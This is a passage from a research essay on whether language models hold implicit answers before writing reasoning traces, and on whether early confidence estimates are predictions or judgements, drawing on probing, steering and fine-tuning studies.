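| One fact, such as a country's capital | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two facts, such as the currency of the country where a celebrity was born | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps, such as a deduction from stated rules | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

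The researchers could nearly always read single facts from the model before it wrote its reasoning trace, but almost never the order of objects. For the puzzles, they could read a wrong answer more often than the right one. A puzzle can have several wrong options, and the researchers counted whichever ranked highest, so this result does not mean that the model favoured wrong answers.

The number of steps does not fully explain the pattern. Answers were less readable for questions that combined two facts than for questions with several steps of deduction. The two-fact questions require the model to recall both facts, whereas a deduction starts from information in the prompt and may end in one of only a few words, such as "True" or "False".

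These percentages probably overstate how often answers are readable across all questions of each type. The model got more than half of the two-fact questions wrong, and the ones it got right were probably the easiest for it. Zahedi and colleagues also made no edits in this experiment, so the experiment shows that an answer was present but not that the model used it.

The ordering puzzles come from the same collection as the ordering questions in Cox and colleagues' experiment, where probes predicted the answer better than chance. The two results are compatible because Cox and colleagues' models only had to say whether a given statement was right, and a trained probe can detect a weak leaning toward an answer that never becomes a lens's top word.

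Together, the experiments indicate that an answer is usually readable before the trace when a question asks for a single fact, a simple social judgement or a choice of tool. When a question combines two facts or needs a short deduction, the answer is readable about half the time. Answers to calculations, ordering puzzles and hard science questions mostly emerge as the model writes. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. If the pattern in the R1 family holds more widely, larger models will have implicit answers to more of these questions.

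## Whether an unwritten answer turns a prediction into a judgement

When a question asks for a single well-known fact, a model often has an answer in its activations before it writes a word. This suggests an argument against sorting confidence estimates by whether they come before or after the answer:

1. Before a model writes anything, it sometimes has an implicit answer.
2. A confidence that it states at that point can draw on the implicit answer.
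3. A confidence that draws on a candidate answer is a judgement of that candidate.
4. "Before answering" therefore does not mark one kind of estimate.

We can call this the *instability argument*. If it is right, a model can make a judgement at the start of a run, when nothing in the text shows that it has a candidate answer to judge.

### Reading the final answer or the next word

Much of the evidence for implicit answers comes from probes, but a probe applied partway through a trace may detect the next word rather than the final answer. Just before a model writes "145", its activations must contain what it needs to produce "145", whether it later accepts or rejects that number.

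Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used *emission-controlled probing* to separate the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer. They trained one probe to identify each, using the same design for both. They placed both probes at the same point in the trace, immediately before the model first named a wrong candidate, because the two targets differ there.

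Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles that list several candidates in equivalent roles, so the wording doesn't reveal the answer. They also used ordering puzzles. They prompted the models to reason in ordinary text and switched off any separate reasoning mode. The table covers only runs that ended in the right answer.

| Model and task | Positions | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
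|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordering puzzles | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

At none of these positions in DecisionDepth had the right answer appeared in the text yet. The probe for the next candidate was nearly always right with Qwen, while the probe for the final answer did little better than guessing. In a larger set of 883 positions, including some after the model had named the right answer, the final answer was weakly readable (23.2%, chance 18.7%).

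The final answer was also hard to decode elsewhere in Qwen's DecisionDepth traces. At the prompt, the probe identified it 17.8% of the time, against 18.0% by chance, although the model went on to solve 98.7% of the puzzles. The probe's accuracy was still 18% sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, then rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. At that last position, the probe could simply be detecting the word about to appear, so high accuracy there is not enough to show that the model had settled on its answer.

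A probe can also fail because it is too weak. To check this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations and retrained the probe. It identified the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth. Without the added signal it managed only 22.1%, so any natural signal of the same form must be very faint. The model could still represent its answer in some other form. On the ordering puzzles, the probe missed even the signal at a tenth of full strength, so its failure there is much weaker evidence that a natural signal is absent.

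### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. This time the probe could use the whole trace so far, like the one Boppana and colleagues used. Where the next option the model named differed from its final answer, the probe for the next option beat a constant guess by 23 percentage points, while the probe for the final answer beat it by 63.

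That comparison favours the final answer because it stays the same throughout a trace, while the next option keeps changing. But two other results suggest that the probe had found a real implicit answer. Before the trace had mentioned any option, the probe was already 40 points better than a constant guess. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's own answer 80% of the time and the right answer only 12% of the time, so it was predicting what the model would answer rather than which answer was right.

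It is unclear why the two experiments disagree, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between them. The researchers tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probe for the next candidate did not train reliably on DecisionDepth, so they could not make the comparison. Two earlier attempts at the MMLU experiment, on other models, had failed their validity checks. All the models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

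The first premise of the instability argument still holds, because it requires only that models *sometimes* have an implicit answer. The next-word problem mainly affects probes within a trace. Cox and colleagues placed theirs at the end of a prompt asking the model to think step by step, where the next word is not normally "yes" or "no". But the DecisionDepth results show that the premise fails for some questions. Llama got 17.8% of those puzzles right when it had to answer immediately, which is no better than chance, and 51.1% right after reasoning. Any confidence it stated before reasoning would have been a prediction made without a useful candidate answer.

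The model may be able to produce an answer on request even when that answer is unreadable. Qwen3.5-4B got 58% of the ordering puzzles right when it answered immediately, far above chance. Asking the model "Will you get this right?" might prompt a similar attempt while it processes the request, much as the question may prompt a person to try to remember.

### Present in the activations or used in the report

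Even if a model has an implicit answer, its stated confidence may not depend on that answer. Showing that it does requires an intervention, because a probe can show only that the answer is present.

Kumaran and colleagues found that interventions at the colon just before Gemma's answer had no effect on its later confidence rating, although a probe there could predict about 20% of the variation in that rating. The lack of effect does not refute the second premise, because Gemma gave its rating after answering and could use the answer. A model asked for its confidence first has only the information available before it answers.

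Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one prompt to ask only for an answer and another to ask only for the model's confidence that it could answer correctly. The output of a linear probe on activations from the answering prompt correlated at 0.80 with how often Qwen2.5-7B got each question right over 50 attempts. A second probe, on activations from the confidence prompt, predicted the confidence the model was about to state.

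The two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has accurate information about its chances but fails to put it into words. The angle is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If w and v are the two weight vectors and Σ is the covariance of the activations, the covariance of the probes' outputs is

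wᵀΣv

This can be large even when w and v are at right angles, because different activations often rise and fall together. The probes also came from different prompts, which would reduce their overlap. When Miao and Ungar instead took the difference between average activations within the confidence prompt, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a cosine of up to 0.26. Two unrelated directions among thousands of activations would almost never overlap that much, so early confidence seems somewhat related to real ability.

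Even a perfect match would not establish the second premise, because the accuracy probe tracks the solve rate. A model could estimate that rate from the difficulty of the question without having reached any particular answer.

Decisions to abstain are more relevant, since a model makes them before or instead of giving an answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B several answer options and the option to abstain. They steered the model along a direction that tracks whether it strongly prefers its best answer to abstaining. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. The model's confidence shifted from abstaining to the real answer options, so the decision depends on its confidence in those options. The size of the effect is less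 informative, because the researchers used the preference for answering over abstaining to define the direction.

### Whether familiarity explains early confidence equally well

Familiar names in a question could also make a model confident even if it has no answer in mind. We would often expect the same results whether its confidence came from familiar names or from an unwritten answer.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested early confidence in Qwen2.5-7B after training it to judge whether it could answer. They asked the model, "Can you answer this question correctly?" and measured its confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They then selected 1,149 trivia questions on which all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. Confidence averaged 0.41 on questions where no wrong answer made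 up more than a fifth of the samples, and 0.81 where one wrong answer made up more than four fifths.

We would expect this if the model's early confidence depended on how strongly it favoured one candidate, right or wrong. But a famous name in the question could both make the answers more consistent and raise the confidence directly. The overall correlation was only 0.24, and just 31 questions were in the most consistent group.

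In another experiment, Fu and colleagues placed short texts before 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Related and correct sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Related but incorrect sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

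Adding unrelated words to the prompt cut confidence by more than 40 points while accuracy rose slightly. Early confidence must therefore depend on more than the model's chance of answering correctly. The evidence that it depends on familiarity is weaker. Related words raised confidence by 7.5 points and accuracy by 7.0, so the added confidence was justified. The large drop came from unrelated words, which may have lowered confidence simply by making the prompt look odd.

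Incorrect related sentences produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy. This result fits both explanations, because such sentences make the topic more familiar but may also supply a wrong candidate answer. All of these figures come from a model trained to make the judgement, so without the same tests on the original model, they don't show what an ordinary model does.

Steering gives stronger evidence for familiarity. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), a model normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. When the researchers strengthened a feature associated with known people, the model made up an answer. There was no fact about Brown to retrieve, so the feature can lead a model to answer without one, although it may also have led the model to form an invented answer internally. Strengthening a feature associated with unknown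 people made the model refuse to answer about a well-known player.

In these tests, causing refusals was much easier than preventing them. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it. The evidence therefore supports familiarity as an explanation of early confidence at least as well as it supports an implicit answer.

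### Changing the answer to see whether confidence follows

One way to decide between the explanations is to change a model's implicit answer, keep the question the same and measure its early confidence. The closest existing experiments change what the model knows.

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on trivia answers. Accuracy rose in every model, but in six of them early confidence became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it could not. In a longer experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions it had trained on rose from 68% to 87%, while the AUROC of its early confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.46. The model now rated almost every question as answerable, including new questions, on which its accuracy had dropped from 67% to 55%.

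Fine-tuning changes much of the network and may have damaged whatever produces the "yes" or "no". A more targeted test used MEMIT, which edits chosen facts directly in a model's weights. Editing 200 facts raised accuracy on them from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC of early confidence went from 0.59 to 0.55. The AUROC of 0.59 is unreliable because only seven of the 200 answers were right before the edit. AUROC is also the wrong measure here, because it would have stayed the same if confidence had risen equally for every edited fact, even though confidence would then have largely followed the new answers.

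Training can strengthen the link between early confidence and current knowledge. Fu and colleagues saved versions of the model at several stages of learning new answers and trained its judgement on all of them, which raised its AUROC on new questions from 0.60 to 0.77. When the model learned two more batches of facts, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 if the judgement was left unchanged after the first batch, but stayed at about 0.80 if it was retrained for each batch. This supports the second premise as a claim about what models *can* do, though the trained judgement might rely on some other sign of recent learning rather than on the answer itself.

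A more decisive experiment would work on one question at a time, without changing the weights. The prompt would put the question first and then ask for either an answer or a confidence estimate, so the activations up to the end of the question would be the same in both versions. The researchers would alter those activations, then use the answer version to check that the answer had changed and the confidence version to measure confidence. Three changes to the activations would separate the explanations.

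| Early confidence depends on | Extra mentions of the question's names | Weaker candidate | Equally strong but wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How familiar the question is | Rises | No change | No change |
| How strongly the model favours one candidate | No change | Falls | No change |
| How well the candidate fits the question | No change | May fall | Falls |

The last column matters most for the instability argument. If a model's confidence depends only on the strength of its candidate answer, that confidence reflects how settled the answer is, and it would be the same for a wrong answer as for an equally strong right one. Any fall in the last column may be small, since Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong answers when asked to check them.

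The wrong candidate has to be wrong for the question as the model understands it. Pushing the activations directly towards a different answer, as Cox and colleagues did, would therefore work better than swapping one state for another inside the network, as Zahedi and colleagues did. After a swap, the new capital fits the new state, so the model might have no reason to lose confidence. Cox and colleagues steered while the model was writing its trace, but here the push would have to end before the model is asked for its confidence.

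Changing the word a model is about to write may not change its final answer, so the answer must be checked too. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention.

The push must also not change the confidence directly. Miao and Ungar steered Llama-3.1-8B along its confidence direction and moved its average confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86% without giving it any new information. Researchers would therefore have to remove that direction from the push. They would also need pushes of the same size in unrelated directions for comparison, since Cox and colleagues often could not extract an answer from strongly steered responses.

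### A candidate the model may abandon

Even if the experiment shows that early confidence follows the implicit answer, the third premise would still need defending, because a model can use a candidate answer as evidence without estimating whether that candidate is correct. For example, it may use its first idea to predict how the whole run will end, just as a doctor may use a first impression of a patient to predict whether tests will find the cause.

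The difference shows up in the numbers when the model may change its mind. Let c be the chance that the early candidate is right. Let k be the chance that the run ends correctly if the candidate is right, and g the chance that it ends correctly if the candidate is wrong. The chance of eventual success is

S = ck + (1 − c)g

and it differs from the chance that the candidate is right by

S − c = (1 − c)g − c(1 − k)

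The first term on the right is the chance that the model replaces a wrong candidate with the right answer, and the second is the chance that it abandons a right one. The earlier example, with a 20% chance for 155 and a 60% chance of eventual success, fits a model that always keeps a right candidate and corrects half of its wrong ones, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the model never revises its answer, k is 1 and g is 0, so the chance of eventual success equals the chance that the candidate is right.

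On some tasks, a well-calibrated model's confidence in its early candidate answer would differ widely from its confidence in its final answer. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the ordering puzzles rose from 58% when it answered immediately to 85% after reasoning. If its immediate answer counts as its early candidate, well-calibrated judgements of that candidate would average 58%, while well-calibrated predictions about the final answer, made at the same moment, would average 85%. On the social questions that Cox and colleagues used, both averages would be about 86%.

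Models seldom revise an answer once they have written it as a conclusion. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, marked every sentence in which three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped. In 84% to 89% of runs, all of these sentences gave the same answer, although the models stated an answer six to ten times per run on average. Unwritten candidates seem to be less stable. When Datta and colleagues forced answers to mathematics problems before and during the trace, the first forced answer stayed the same to the end in only 8% to 31% of cases. The two studies used different models and questions, and some forced answers are little more than guesses. Still, the chance that a candidate is right and the chance that the final answer will be right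 seem most likely to differ before the model writes its first conclusion. The instability argument is about part of that period.

Confidence in a candidate answer can also affect whether the model keeps it. Cheng and colleagues derived a steering direction from models' confidence ratings of their candidates and applied it just after a candidate appeared. Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word was one like "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. Low confidence in a candidate can therefore cause the model to look for a better one. A model that used this low confidence to predict whether its final answer would be correct would underestimate its chances on the questions where reasoning helps.

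An early estimate of correctness could be a judgement of the answer the model would give immediately or a prediction about its answer after reasoning. Researchers could test this by scoring the estimate against the correctness of each answer. A higher AUROC for the immediate answer would suggest that the estimate is a judgement of that early answer. The comparison would be informative only on tasks where the two answers often differ.

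### Two ways to keep the distinction

One reply to the instability argument is to define "before answering" by the written text. An estimate comes before the answer if the model has not yet written a candidate answer, whatever its activations contain. This definition is easy to apply to any model whose full text is available, and readers can use it to tell when an estimate was made.

The definition still needs a rule for what counts as writing an answer. On DecisionDepth, a trace often names a wrong candidate only to rule it out, and it would be odd to say that the model had answered at that point. Cheng and colleagues count a sentence only if the model is concluding in favour of an answer, and exclude guesses and doubts. This rule is workable, but outsiders cannot apply it or any other such rule to a hidden trace. The definition also ignores what an estimate is about, so if a model answers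 and then forecasts the result of a fresh run, the definition misclassifies that forecast.

The other reply is that the distinction holds even though some cases are borderline. A confidence stated before working through a long ordering puzzle is clearly a prediction, and a rating of a finished answer is clearly a judgement. Between these cases, evidence accumulates gradually. Fu and colleagues showed their model growing portions of its own solutions to 440 mathematics problems and asked whether it could solve them. AUROC was 0.60 with the question alone, 0.67 with half the solution, 0.74 with three quarters and 0.91 with all of it. This series has no natural dividing point, but AUROC is much higher with the full solution than with the question alone.

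This reply is stronger because the borderline cases are mostly harmless. If the model is certain to keep its implicit answer, the chance that this answer is right equals the chance of eventual success, so a user gets the same number whether it is called a prediction or a judgement. If the model may change its answer, the two chances can differ, and researchers can then test which one the number matches. The instability argument shows that position alone doesn't identify the kind of estimate, but not that there is only one kind.

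A model's early confidence number might be a general impression, formed from familiarity, difficulty and a half-formed answer, that matches neither its chance of being right now nor its chance of being right after reasoning. Researchers could test for this by asking the model, before it reasons, how likely it is to be right if it answers now and how likely it is to be right after reasoning. On ordering puzzles like those given to Qwen3.5-4B, a model that distinguishes the two should give clearly different numbers, on average near 58% and 85%. If it gives the same number for both, its confidence does not reflect the difference, even though the outcomes still differ.
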